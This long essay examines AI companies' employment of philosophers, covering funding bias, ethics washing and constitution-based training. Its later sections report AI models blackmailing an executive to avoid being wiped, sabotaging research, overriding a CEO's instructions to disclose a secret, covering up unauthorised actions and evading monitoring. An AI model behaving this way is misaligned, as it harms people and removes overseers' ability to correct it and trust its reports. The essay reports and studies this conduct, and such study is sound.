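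Even a careful reader can be misled in this way. Suppose heavy chatbot users are lonelier than other people, and there are two possible explanations: the chatbot's design makes people lonely, or lonely people seek out chatbots. A reader gives each explanation an independent 50% chance, then assumes that at least one must be true, which raises the probability that the design is to blame to 67%. The company chooses to fund a study of the second explanation, and the study proves that lonely people seek out chatbots. The probability that the design is to blame falls back to 50%, though the study did not test the design. If the design is also to blame, the reader has moved further from the truth by reasoning correctly from a true finding.

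Snowdon (2025), in *The Playbook*, calls the claim that other industries follow a tobacco playbook "fatuous" and says that campaigners use it to exclude opponents from policy making. The comparison can certainly be used that way. Abdalla and Abdalla say that they chose it partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes. They also concede that most people think big technology companies have done more good than harm, and admit that they cannot prove any intention to manipulate research. Historians know what tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced them to release their internal documents. But industrial selection doesn't require a bad intention, so this part of the comparison can hold even if AI companies fund ethics for good reasons.

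### From experiments to arguments

Readers can check a philosophical argument for themselves, whoever paid for it, because the argument is on the page. Readers of a drug trial have to trust the researchers, since they cannot see the patients or any data the researchers left out.

Victor Kumar, a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI and has taken none of the industry's money, calls this difference "real but misleading" in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (2026). In his view, funding can't make a sound argument unsound, but it can affect which questions philosophers ask, how much space they give to strong and weak objections, and how bold a conclusion they draw. Readers see the results of these choices but can't see that the author might have chosen differently. For example, a company could fund philosophers who argue that a world without work can still be meaningful. Even if every paper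 were sound, the literature as a whole could leave the impression that mass unemployment would be fine.

Specialists have some protection against this because they know which objections a paper has left out, unlike a legislator's assistant who reads three papers before a hearing. But many arguments in AI ethics also rely on facts that no reader can check, such as how users respond to an unreleased model, so even specialists have to take those facts on trust, as readers of a drug trial do.

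Tobacco companies' lawyers also hired professional historians, according to Kyriakoudes in *The tobacco industry's deadly distortions of history*. The historians testified that the public had long known cigarettes were addictive and deadly, which helped the companies argue that smokers had accepted the risk. Kyriakoudes calls the historians' idea of common knowledge absurd, so this may be a case of bad history rather than the selection of honest work, but it shows that companies can use scholars whose work involves no experiments.

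Money should matter less in philosophy than in cardiology in one respect, because a philosopher can write a paper without funding, while a heart researcher needs funding to run a large trial. In the example about AI companions, if company money had raised the output of the twenty funded supporters by only half, the supportive share of papers would have risen from 30% to 36% instead of to 50%. Philosophical work that tests models is more like cardiology, because it requires computing power and access that companies control.

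In other respects philosophy is more exposed. In the models, selection is easier when a field contains a wide range of approaches, and ethicists disagree more than researchers in most fields. On most contested questions, a company could find a capable philosopher who already holds the view that suits it. Cardiologists eventually discovered their mistake by counting deaths in the 1989 trial, but no experiment will prove that an ethicist gave too little weight to an objection.

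### What researchers have measured

The evidence is strongest in medicine. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto summarise reviews that compared industry-sponsored studies with independent ones. The sponsored studies were significantly more likely to favour the sponsor, yet their methods were at least as good by the usual standards. Selection or suppression of unwelcome results could explain this, and the two may well occur together. Drug Discovery News describes a study of drug trials that found strong evidence of suppression.

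For AI, the best-known figures come from *The Grey Hoodie Project*. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla searched the web pages and CVs of computer science research professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for evidence of funding from fourteen large technology companies. They counted professors as ethicists if they had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. The percentages exclude professors whose funding the Abdallas couldn't establish.

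| Group | Grant or award from a company | Any financial tie, including past jobs and student funding |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science professors | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Those working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Those with an AI ethics paper | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

Critics can fairly cite the 97% as evidence that nearly all of these ethicists had some connection to the industry, but a summer internship years earlier would count as one. The 58% is more relevant to current influence. That share is the same among AI researchers in general, so it doesn't suggest that companies took a special interest in ethicists. It is also uncertain, because the Abdallas could not classify another 16 ethicists. The true share was between 39% and 71%, depending on how many of those 16 had grants.

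The study is old and small, as Callender acknowledged when he linked to it in the comments on the Daily Nous post, calling the dataset "super small". It also covers computer scientists at four elite universities, not philosophers. Most importantly, the Abdallas did not record what the professors argued, so they could not detect industrial selection, which would require finding that companies preferred professors with convenient views.

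The industry's presence in the field has probably grown since then. A 2023 Stanford analysis found that authorship of AI ethics papers was shifting from academics towards people with industry ties, according to the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*. O'Connor told the journal *Science* that there had been "much, much more connection" between industry and philosophy in the past five years, as quoted in UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026). She is well placed to notice such a change, but her remark is an impression rather than a count.

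In a larger recent study, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers on social media in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. They looked for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the period covered by each journal's disclosure rules. Forty-nine per cent of the papers had such an author, but only 20% showed any tie to industry in print. Papers with ties received about twice as much attention, including citations, news coverage and mentions in policy documents.

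The field's members depend less on industry than one would think from the 49% figure. Only 21% of the authors had a tie, and if those ties were spread at random, about half of all three-author papers would include at least one author with a tie. But the ties were concentrated, with a tenth of the authors accounting for 79% of the years of industry funding and collaboration, as one would expect if companies invested heavily in a few chosen people.

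The researchers also found that papers with industry ties were unusually common in work on people sharing misinformation and unusually rare in work on how platforms behave. That fits the worry about distraction. The study can't show whether companies chose researchers who already preferred the first subject or researchers changed subject after getting involved with the companies. O'Connor is an author of this study, the 2025 article and the propagandist model, so much of the case for worrying about industry influence on technology research comes from a small group of collaborators.

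### Which way philosophy leans

Kumar accepts that philosophers should disclose industry money, but thinks people who worry about an industry takeover are wrong about the direction of the bias. He says the vast majority of work in AI ethics is critical of AI, including long discussions of biased algorithms, surveillance, manipulation, job losses and environmental damage. In his view, a few enthusiasts with industry funding hardly skew this literature and may make it slightly less lopsided.

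Kumar draws on *The Negativity Crisis of AI Ethics* (Königs 2025), which argues that the way the field is organised pressures ethicists to portray AI critically. Kumar explains that a paper about AI is far more likely to be published if it finds a problem, and a grant application has to identify an ethical problem that needs research. This is also a form of selection, though no company directs it. Academics have personal reasons for hostility too, and Kumar cites the psychologist Paul Bloom's remark that asking them about AI is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. Chatbots have forced academics to redesign their courses, flooded journals with poor submissions and threatened the status that comes from being paid to think.

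Kumar thinks charitable foundations tilt philosophy more than AI companies do. His main example is the Mellon Foundation, which he says has a virtual monopoly on humanities funding and decided in 2020 to prioritise social justice in all its grants. He cites a report in The Atlantic that academics were "twisting their research into a social-justice pretzel" to get the money. If the report is accurate, applicants were changing their work, which goes beyond selection. Kumar discloses that his essay had support from the John Templeton Foundation, another large funder of philosophy.

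This argument is plausible, but Kumar offers no count of critical and favourable papers. As he recognises, a count would not settle whether the field was biased, because the right amount of criticism depends on how harmful AI is. One journal editor who commented on the essay had seen nearly a dozen submissions that seemed to be machine-written, and the most common type argued that relying on AI damages our knowledge in some way. That suggests criticism has become a standard formula for papers about AI, though so few submissions to one editor are weak evidence about the field.

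Callender replied that the tobacco strategy works even when biased research is in the minority. Public and non-profit bodies paid for most of the research linking smoking to cancer, and a handful of scientists did a great deal to spread doubt about climate change. Companies used company-funded research in congressional testimony and the press, where it had far more influence than its share of the literature would suggest.

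The propagandist model supports Callender's point that a small group can have a large effect, since a single propagandist could mislead policy makers while the scientists themselves got the answer right. But in Callender's tobacco and climate examples the majority was right about a matter of fact, so these examples don't show that the effect would be bad in AI ethics. If Königs is correct that AI ethics is too negative, a funded minority could be moving public opinion closer to the truth.

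Kumar answered that he had been responding only to the idea that industry-funded work was flooding the field. He still held that professional and social incentives distort the field more than company money does, and in the opposite direction. He called the demand for disclosure "correct but misleading" because it singles out the weaker influence.

But biases in opposite directions may not cancel out. Academic careers may reward criticism of almost any kind, while a company has most to gain on particular questions, such as whether it should be liable for what its model tells a suicidal user. A field could be hostile to AI in general and still be lenient towards companies on liability.

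Criticism of a technology can also suit the company that makes it. In the social media study, the topic with the most industry ties was the spread of false stories, which is a harm, but much of the research focused on the people who shared them. Kumar suggests that companies may fund research on extinction risk from AI because it makes their products seem more powerful. A count of critical papers would classify such work as anti-industry. It would be more useful to compare, question by question, how often funded and unfunded philosophers recommend things that would cost the funders money.

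## Ethics washing: when hiring philosophers works as publicity

A company can gain from employing philosophers even if it ignores their advice, because customers, regulators and recruits may trust it more for employing them. Critics call this ethics washing, after greenwashing, in which a company advertises a concern for the environment that its conduct doesn't reflect.

### A test with two parts

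*When There's no Fun in Funding* (Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues) describes ethics washing as companies co-opting ethicists to look more ethical than they probably are. In such cases, the ethicists' conclusions don't significantly affect whether anyone adopts the technology. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) adds that companies also have a political motive for using the language of ethics, which is to argue that they can regulate themselves.

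Outsiders can rarely prove a motive. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, reviewed the scholarly definitions and found that some depend on a company's intentions and others on its behaviour. They chose behaviour because people outside a company can observe it. Combining their approach with Herzog's definition gives a test with two parts. A company is ethics washing if:

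1. it publicly claims to take ethics seriously, and points to its ethicists or their work as evidence; and
2. that work has no significant effect on its decisions.

A company that ignores ethics and never mentions it may be behaving badly, but it is not ethics washing. A company that boasts about its philosophers and does what they recommend is not ethics washing either.

The clearest example is a council of outside advisers that Google announced on 26 March 2019 to help it apply its AI principles to hard cases such as facial recognition. The members were unpaid, would meet four times a year, and could only make recommendations, which Google's research teams were free to ignore. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, following criticism of its membership. Critics who call it ethics washing are judging its design, since it never advised on anything, but the design was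 weak enough to make the charge fair.

Most cases are harder to judge because "significant" is vague. Suppose a company adopts 30 of its philosopher's 40 recommendations in a year. If the product team had already planned 27 of them, the philosopher changed three decisions. Those might be three changes of wording, or one of them might have stopped a dangerous launch, so the adoption rate is a poor measure of the philosopher's influence.

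The effect also has to be judged against what the company claims. Biddle and colleagues imagine an ethics office that has real power and changes many decisions, but lets products skip its review when a deadline is close. If the company tells the public that every product gets a review, the company is still ethics washing. The two-part test therefore catches only the most obvious cases, because a company can pass it while exaggerating.

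### Sincere philosophers in empty jobs

The test does not require the philosopher to be insincere. Herzog and colleagues describe Adam, a character loosely based on research by Corinne Cath and Os Keyes. Adam takes a doctoral post studying responsible uses of AI in government, on a team that includes a large technology firm. He hears at the outset that the team will put his recommendations directly into practice. Once the project starts, his colleagues dispute them, set them aside or ignore them.

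In their other example, which is based on a real case, a law professor named Sarah turns down an invitation to be the ethics adviser on a surveillance project because she thinks it conflicts with human rights. The applicants list her as the adviser anyway, and the project gets its grant.

Paula Boddington, who has written a book on AI ethics, described a similar experience in a comment on the post. Almost twenty years ago, Boddington took a job as the ethicist on a European genomics project and found there was basically nothing to do. The job existed because it improved the project's chances of funding. Boddington had a family to support and spent three years making up tasks. More recently, Boddington was watching a documentary about Silicon Valley when the camera lingered on a copy of the book, lying on a coffee table at Anthropic. Boddington concluded that it was there for show, though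 viewers couldn't tell from the shot whether anyone had read it.

Adam could at least notice that his colleagues ignored him, but someone who takes a chair that a company endowed in anticipation of a scandal may never learn why the job exists. A company philosopher therefore does little to answer the charge of ethics washing by saying that they and their colleagues mean well. Rozeboom argues in *Corporate Sincerity* that a company is sincere when the values it expresses guide what it says or does. By that standard, a company could be insincere even if all its employees were honest.

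### Altman's hundreds of philosophers

In September 2025 the broadcaster Tucker Carlson asked Sam Altman whom OpenAI had consulted about the moral rules for ChatGPT. According to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025), Altman answered that it had consulted "hundreds of moral philosophers", then described them as people who had thought about the ethics of technology. That description may also cover lawyers, engineers and others. The Week later reported that OpenAI had "employed" hundreds of moral philosophers, a much bigger claim than Altman made.

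The answer meets the first part of the test, since Altman offered the philosophers as evidence that OpenAI had chosen its rules with care. There is almost no evidence on the second part. OpenAI could not substantiate the figure to The Atlantic, and Altman did not mention any rule that a philosopher had changed. He said that users had changed some rules by persuading the company that blocking one thing had also blocked something important.

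OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists staff from research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal, communications and global affairs as contributors to the rules. It does not mention philosophers, though some of those staff may have philosophical training, and outside philosophers may have influenced them informally.

OpenAI can document a consultation when it wants to. Two weeks before the interview, it published *Collective alignment* (2025), a study in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. Their rankings matched the company's rules about 80% of the time. Where the two differed, OpenAI adopted some changes and rejected or postponed others. It also released the data. Anthropic consulted around 15 religious thinkers at a meeting in March 2026. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* describes the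 meeting and names some of the participants, so a reporter can ask them what came of their advice.

Biddle and colleagues argue that a company that advertises its ethics takes on a duty to answer questions about them, and that failing to answer is some evidence of ethics washing. They add that other evidence can outweigh this. OpenAI may have held hundreds of conversations and kept poor records. In Altman's favour, he did not use the philosophers to avoid responsibility. Fortune (2025) noted that philosophers and ethicists inform the rules but that Altman and the board decide, and Altman told Carlson that he was the person to hold accountable. Most likely, he exaggerated a real but loose consultation, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it mattered.

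### Askell as a public face

Anthropic has used Amanda Askell in its publicity since at least June 2024, when it released a video in which a member of its communications staff interviewed her about Claude's personality. DARG's *Smash the vase* (2025), by researchers at Loughborough University, transcribes part of the video, notes that Anthropic made it as promotion, and calls Askell the company's "public figurehead" on ethics and alignment. Journalists have added to the publicity. Time reported that her nickname at the company is the "Claude whisperer". The podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 mocked an article in Future Perfect that cast her as Claude's mother. The article disclosed that a major funder of one of Future Perfect's backers was also an early investor in Anthropic.

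So Anthropic easily meets the first part of the test. The best evidence on the second part emerged by accident in late 2025, when Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its own values, which became known as the soul document. Willison (2026) recounts that Askell confirmed Anthropic had used it in training, and that the company later published the full constitution. Anthropic was therefore training Claude on the text before the public had seen it, which would be strange if the text were written only for show.

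This shows that the company used the work, though not how much the text changed Claude's behaviour. Lawfare describes Askell as the constitution's primary author and the leader of a team, so her place in the company's work is more secure than Adam's was on his project.

Herzog's definition sets a harder standard, because it depends on whether ethical work affects the adoption of a technology. A constitution influences how Claude treats a grieving user, but it does not decide whether Anthropic should build a more powerful Claude or sell it to an army. Anthropic can fairly present Askell's work as evidence that it has thought carefully about Claude's character. But if customers or legislators take the work as evidence that the company is safe to leave unregulated, which it was never meant to show, Anthropic benefits from their mistake whether or not it encourages it.

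### Whether talk of machine minds is hype

Some critics worry less that hiring philosophers makes an AI company look ethical than that it makes the company's work look powerful. Edward Harcourt, a philosopher who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, told WIRED that it helps technology companies if people believe they are doing something "incredibly unusual and incredibly powerful". David Leslie, who has also criticised the limits on what company ethicists may ask, shares the worry that talk of machine minds and superintelligence feeds hype. Moneywise quoted Harcourt and then explained that hiring philosophers makes consumers think a company's models are more ethical, which is a different accusation. A philosopher could have so much influence over a company's decisions that nobody could call the post ethics washing, and still make the company's products sound more impressive than they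 are.

The hype argument assumes that philosophers make the public think more highly of the models, that companies profit from this, and that the public's impression is exaggerated. The first two assumptions are plausible, though nobody seems to have measured how much a philosopher affects public opinion beyond the effect of advertising and news coverage. The third is the weakest, at least for the models' abilities. In Capital Brief's *Fear and policy in San Francisco*, Askell recalls warning, when OpenAI released its early model GPT-2, that students would use AI for homework and might have to go back to exams on paper. People accused her of hyping the technology, but the prediction now looks ordinary. One successful forecast, chosen by the forecaster, is weak evidence, but language models have since gained other abilities that many people dismissed as hype, so a critic now has to say which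 claim is exaggerated.

The accusation is stronger when it concerns consciousness, because no test can show whether a model has experiences. Defenders reply that a company would be foolish to promote the idea that its models are conscious, since moral status for AI would cost it money. If a model's interests counted, its owner might have to let it refuse work, keep old versions running or give up some kinds of training. If a company earned $10 billion a year from a model, letting it refuse 2% of its tasks would cost the company $200 million a year. Altman told Carlson that the models are not alive and do not seem alive to him.

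This reply answers the claim that companies want the public to conclude that their models are conscious, but it is weaker against the claim that they benefit from keeping the question open. A company gets publicity as soon as it hires someone to study machine consciousness, but it faces the drawbacks only if the research reaches a conclusion and somebody makes the company act on it.

The character work raises a related problem, since a warm personality may mislead people about what a model is. Askell told Time that a robotic manner could be worse because people might take the model for an authority, whereas signs that it is "not this grand source of authority" could make them more careful. Both effects could be real, and an experiment could compare how readily people believe the same false answer when it is given in a warm or a robotic style.

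Askell has also said that she welcomes marketing pressure if it makes the models better. Such pressure can help. Biddle and colleagues list customer pressure among the things that can give an ethics office power, because a company that sells itself on good character will lose business if its model behaves badly. But the pressure works only on faults that customers can see. Customers will soon notice if a chatbot lectures them, but they are much less likely to notice if it flatters them, and they may prefer a chatbot that does.

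### Longtermism as ideological cover

Alice Crary criticizes philosophical ideas that companies find useful, whoever came up with them. She mainly criticizes longtermism, which prioritizes the very long-run future. Crary traces it to transhumanism, a movement to overcome human limits such as ageing through technology. Nick Bostrom belonged to a transhumanist email list as a graduate student, and in Crary's account he turned its ideas into respectable analytic philosophy. Elon Musk later called Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" probably the most important ever written, and has described his own businesses as philanthropy.

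Crary argues that longtermists add up the well-being of everyone who might ever live, including vast numbers of digital people. Because the future could contain so many more people than the present, almost any present harm looks small by comparison. If 10,000 trillion people might live in the future, then lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion is worth ten million lives in expectation. AI leaders can then describe building advanced AI as a service to humanity, and treat biased algorithms, exploited workers and energy use as minor problems.

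Crary thinks the moral theory is wrong as well as convenient. Adding up well-being leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are good. A trillion people with one unit of well-being each have 1,000 billion units in total, while ten billion people with 80 units each have only 800 billion. Crary also objects that such calculations leave out history, because people can recognise some injustices only if they know how a social arrangement came about.

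These are serious objections to one version of longtermism. The weakest step in the argument is the one from longtermism to support for the AI companies, because the same arithmetic gives a very strong reason to slow down. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" itself calculates that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Crary's example of the industry's influence on research is also evidence for both sides. She notes that the Future of Life Institute, a longtermist organisation, received $14 million from Musk and $650 million from Vitalik Buterin. But in 2023 the institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause.

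Crary could answer that an ideology can be useful without being consistent, and that executives can quote what it says about a glorious future and leave out what it says about delay. Some executives probably do this. That is a stronger objection to the executives than to the philosophers, although longtermists who see their views misused ought to object publicly.

Even if Crary is right, this is not ethics washing. To meet the second part of the test, ethical work must fail to affect decisions, and Crary fears that longtermism affects them too much. The complaint also doesn't apply to every company philosopher, since Iason Gabriel's research on fairness and on what assistants owe their users does not depend on claims about trillions of future people.

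Crary's further argument, that companies are not close to general intelligence, has held up poorly. In April 2026 she said it was unclear why anyone should expect language models to become "agentic", and called hopes that this ability would simply emerge "more religious than scientific". Language models already work as agents. Given a goal, they plan the steps, use software, detect failures and try other approaches. They often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI has had to write rules for autonomous agents, including guidance to avoid irreversible actions.

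Crary means a more demanding kind of agency, which involves questioning one's own impulses. Philosophers can still argue about whether a model that rejects its own first plan is doing that, but most of the harms that worry Crary do not depend on the answer, because an AI agent can take over an official's decisions without being an agent in that sense.

### Hired to approve

Writing on Biopolitical Philosophy, Mich Ciurria calls it naive to think that technology capitalists have any legitimate interest in ethics. Ciurria thinks they usually hire ethicists to certify projects they have already decided to pursue, and sees the same pattern in the Industrial Revolution, when moral philosophers defended colonisation and the seizure of land as "development". A column in Netopia's *Philosophy Alibi* (2026) gives a popular version of this criticism, in which companies answer complaints about mass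 surveillance and killer robots by pointing out that they have hired philosophers.

The argument needs more than its claim about motives, because a company that cares only about profit can still have commercial reasons to follow an ethicist's advice. It may want to avoid a lawsuit over what its chatbot told a teenager, comply with a new regulation, or keep engineers who would otherwise leave. If profit is the motive, companies should accept ethical advice when it is cheap or pays for itself and resist it when it is expensive. This prediction is more specific than Ciurria's, and testing it would require looking at individual decisions.

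Ciurria's evidence also fits the conclusion badly. Ciurria cites Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, but Gebru did not give the company the approval it wanted. Her case suggests that a company may punish an ethicist for dissent, but it also shows that at least one ethicist on the payroll was doing real criticism. Joe Carlsmith's warning that Anthropic might help to cause human extinction is also hard to read as approval of the company.

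The same post has a better example. By Ciurria's account, Claude disobeyed a chief executive in a research scenario and disclosed a security risk it had been told to keep secret. The researchers said that Claude may have acted ethically but should not be able to override human decisions. Ciurria replies that "human decisions" here means corporate ones, so the owner's wishes override the model's ethics whenever the two conflict.

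The researchers have a good reason for their position, since a model that disobeys whenever it is confident it is right will also disobey when it is wrong. But Ciurria has identified a real limit on what a company philosopher can achieve by improving a model's character. A better character may conflict with the company's instructions more often, and the company has arranged for its instructions to prevail when that happens.

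### Ethics bashing

Critics of ethics washing can go too far and dismiss moral philosophy because companies misuse it. Bietti, a legal scholar, calls this "ethics bashing". In Bietti's view, these critics make three mistakes: they treat ethics as only a communications strategy, they assume that philosophy competes with political organising, and they see moral philosophy as ivory-tower theorising about problems that need practical solutions.

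Bietti's reply is convincing because the critics need moral philosophy themselves. Anyone who accuses a company of ignoring good ethical advice has to be able to tell good advice from bad. Anyone who wants a law instead of an ethics board has to say what the law should protect and why. Ciurria, a philosopher, does not dismiss moral philosophy. Ciurria calls laundering a company's aims a waste of philosophical talent, which implies that the talent has better uses.

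Harcourt worries about hype, but he is also wary of treating ethics as a weapon against AI. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026), he compares ethics washing to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor, but warns against the opposite error of blaming AI alone for human faults, which he calls "us-washing". He remembers a note taped to a till at a railway station that told staff to smile when they gave change. He suggests that people who had already turned a smile into a routine should not be surprised that they went on to build chatbots that commiserate on demand. He includes consumers among these people.

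Harcourt is right that companies sell sympathetic chatbots partly because people want them, but the companies have much more power than their customers. A lonely customer can stop using a chatbot, while the company that makes it can change how it talks to millions of people overnight, and only the company can decide whether its philosophers have a say in that.

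## Whether the philosophers' work makes AI systems safer

A philosopher's work makes AI safer only if the philosopher writes something worth following, the company adopts it, the model behaves differently as a result, and the difference leaves the world less dangerous than it would otherwise have been. A philosopher can therefore influence how a chatbot talks without making anyone safer. There is plenty of evidence about the first step, but less about each later one.

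### From writing to adoption

Claude's constitution is the best-documented case. According to its acknowledgements, Amanda Askell wrote most of the text, while Joe Carlsmith drafted large portions of it and was one of the main people who revised it. Carlsmith also told an audience at Yale Law School in March 2026 that he had helped write the constitution.

Anthropic clearly adopted the constitution, which Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) describe in an interview on the podcast *Scaling Laws* as a 20,000-word text that plays a direct role in training. But its adoption does not show that a philosopher changed the company's mind, because Anthropic asked for a constitution and employs the people who wrote it. Showing that would require a passage that managers first opposed and then accepted.

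At Google DeepMind, product teams are freer to ignore what the philosophers write. In 2024, Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini, Geoff Keeling and dozens of co-authors published a long report, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. Its discussion of anthropomorphism warns that people who treat an assistant as if it were human may trust it too readily or tell it things they would rather keep private. The Next Web partly credits Gabriel's work for Google's policy of training its models not to pretend to be people, but the company had other reasons too. Since 2019, for example, California has barred bots from deceiving people about being bots in order to sell them something or win their vote.

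An older experiment gives firmer evidence of Gabriel's involvement. In 2022 Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind described Sparrow, a research chatbot with rules that included not pretending to have a human identity. Gabriel was one of more than thirty authors. When people tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time, and the model it was built on broke the rules about three times as often. So at least one company philosopher has worked on a project that measurably changed a model's behaviour. But the 8% figure covers all the rules together, and DeepMind never released Sparrow as a product.

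Someone has to do this work because models tend to present themselves as human unless trained otherwise. Anthropic argues that human-like behaviour is largely the default, and reports that Claude once offered to wear a blazer and tie while bringing staff their snacks.

Training models not to claim consciousness can have side effects. Greene (2026), in *Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team says safety features make Gemini less 'spiritual'*, reports four experiments in which Google researchers found that models trained this way also became less willing than people are to attribute minds to other things. The researchers tested three small models from the Llama and Gemma families, not Gemini as the headline says. Their result is still a reason to doubt that a sensible rule about one subject will affect only that subject.

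### How a constitution enters training

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which Askell co-authored, explains how Anthropic trains a model to follow a constitution. The process starts with a base model, which has learned to continue text by training on an enormous amount of it. It can continue a story about a kind machine or a murderous one equally well.

Anthropic first has existing models write many documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that follow it. The base model trains on these as it would on any other text. In supervised learning, the model then trains on sample conversations where an assistant gives the kind of answer the constitution calls for. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts, which makes the model more likely to repeat that behavior.

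Most of what Claude learns from is therefore text that other models wrote about the philosophers' text. This lets a small team influence a large amount of training material. But the models may leave out a careful qualification by Askell, and nobody would notice unless they tested for it.

### What the experiments found

The study grew out of a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional situations where they could reach a goal by doing something terrible. In one, an AI with access to a company's email finds messages showing that an executive called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him, even though they could identify the act as blackmail. One wrote that "using personal information as leverage could be considered blackmail" but went ahead because the stakes were high.

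Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, so when Claude had to act as an agent with tools, it relied on what it had read about AIs, much of it science fiction. Claude misbehaved more when the story gave the AI another name, which supports this explanation.

They then tried different kinds of extra training, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4, whose initial training ended before the blackmail scenario was published. They averaged how often the model misbehaved on three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

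| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the examples with reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises people on their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

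Examples of good behaviour helped much less than examples that also gave reasons. The result for the advice conversations is more surprising, because in them the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. These conversations matched the best of the other methods with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The study's introduction gives the resulting rate as zero, but its detailed results imply about 1%.

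The advice also carried over better to situations unlike the tests. Anthropic had trained an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, directly on made-up temptations, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. The blackmail test alone would not have revealed this remaining misbehavior.

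In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on positive stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. Another Anthropic study, summarised on the company's *Alignment Science Blog*, found that teaching models the content of their specification improved how they generalised from later alignment training.

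This is good evidence that a constitution can change behaviour, but weaker evidence that it matters who writes it. The most important step in preparing the advice conversations was the last, in which Claude reread each conversation beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. But the step added both a second draft and the constitution, so a second draft guided by a different document might have done as well. The researchers also used stories that portrayed AIs with good "mental health", and they think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough.

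A fairer test of the philosophers' contribution would be to train two copies of the same model, one on Askell and Carlsmith's constitution and the other on a document of the same length written by, for example, the company's lawyers. If both copies ended at 1%, the result would be due to the training. If the lawyers' copy ended at 10% instead, the philosophers would have a strong claim to some of the credit. Anthropic could run this experiment fairly cheaply on a small model.

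### How far the training generalises

Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a more pessimistic account of the same company's models. Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

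The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious kind of training worked only on situations like those it covered, and they claim that better methods exist. But they worked mainly with older, smaller models, and Lindsey was writing after Anthropic had been using the better methods on its products for about a year. If those methods had solved the problem, he would have had less reason to write as he did. Neither account is disinterested, since a team explaining why its research is needed may stress problems, and a team that has developed a training method may stress its successes.

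Lindsey also describes failures outside fictional tests, in which Claude and other AI systems aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. These incidents show that the constitution doesn't reliably control Claude, but they can't show whether Claude would have behaved worse without it. Newer models can also do more, and people give them more to do, so the number of incidents could rise even if a typical model's character improved.

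The effect of this work is also getting harder to check. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more of what matters. Kutasov and colleagues found that their models gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think. The gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that the model had not fully taken on the character Askell's team had written for it.

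### Models that disobey

Carlsmith's own doubt about the job was that most extinction risk may come from models that disobey their constitutions, however well the constitutions are written. Suppose, with invented figures, that misaligned AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, with nine percentage points coming from models that disobey their constitutions and one from models that obey bad constitutions. A perfect constitution could then reduce the risk by at most one percentage point.

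The training experiments weaken this objection a little, because they suggest that the content of a constitution affects how well a model follows it. In situations that invited misconduct, a model taught the reasons for good conduct behaved better than one taught only with examples. If a well-argued constitution also cut the risk from disobedience by a tenth, it would remove another 0.9 points, nearly doubling the total reduction in risk.

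Nobody knows whether that would hold for future, more capable models, which matter most. Kutasov and colleagues do not think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and they say that aligning superintelligent models is still an unsolved problem. Evan Hubinger, another co-author, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (posted as evhub, November 2025) that most current models were "pretty well aligned" but that he remained very worried about future ones. A blackmail test can detect a model that misbehaves when it might be caught, but the fear is that a more capable model would know when it could misbehave without being caught.

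### Tests that measure the wrong thing

Philosophers also help design the tests. In 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a framework in Nature for testing the moral competence of language models, which requires more than giving acceptable answers. They identify three difficulties: a model may be imitating moral reasoning in its training data, a moral decision can depend on many details at once, and reasonable people in different cultures disagree about the answers.

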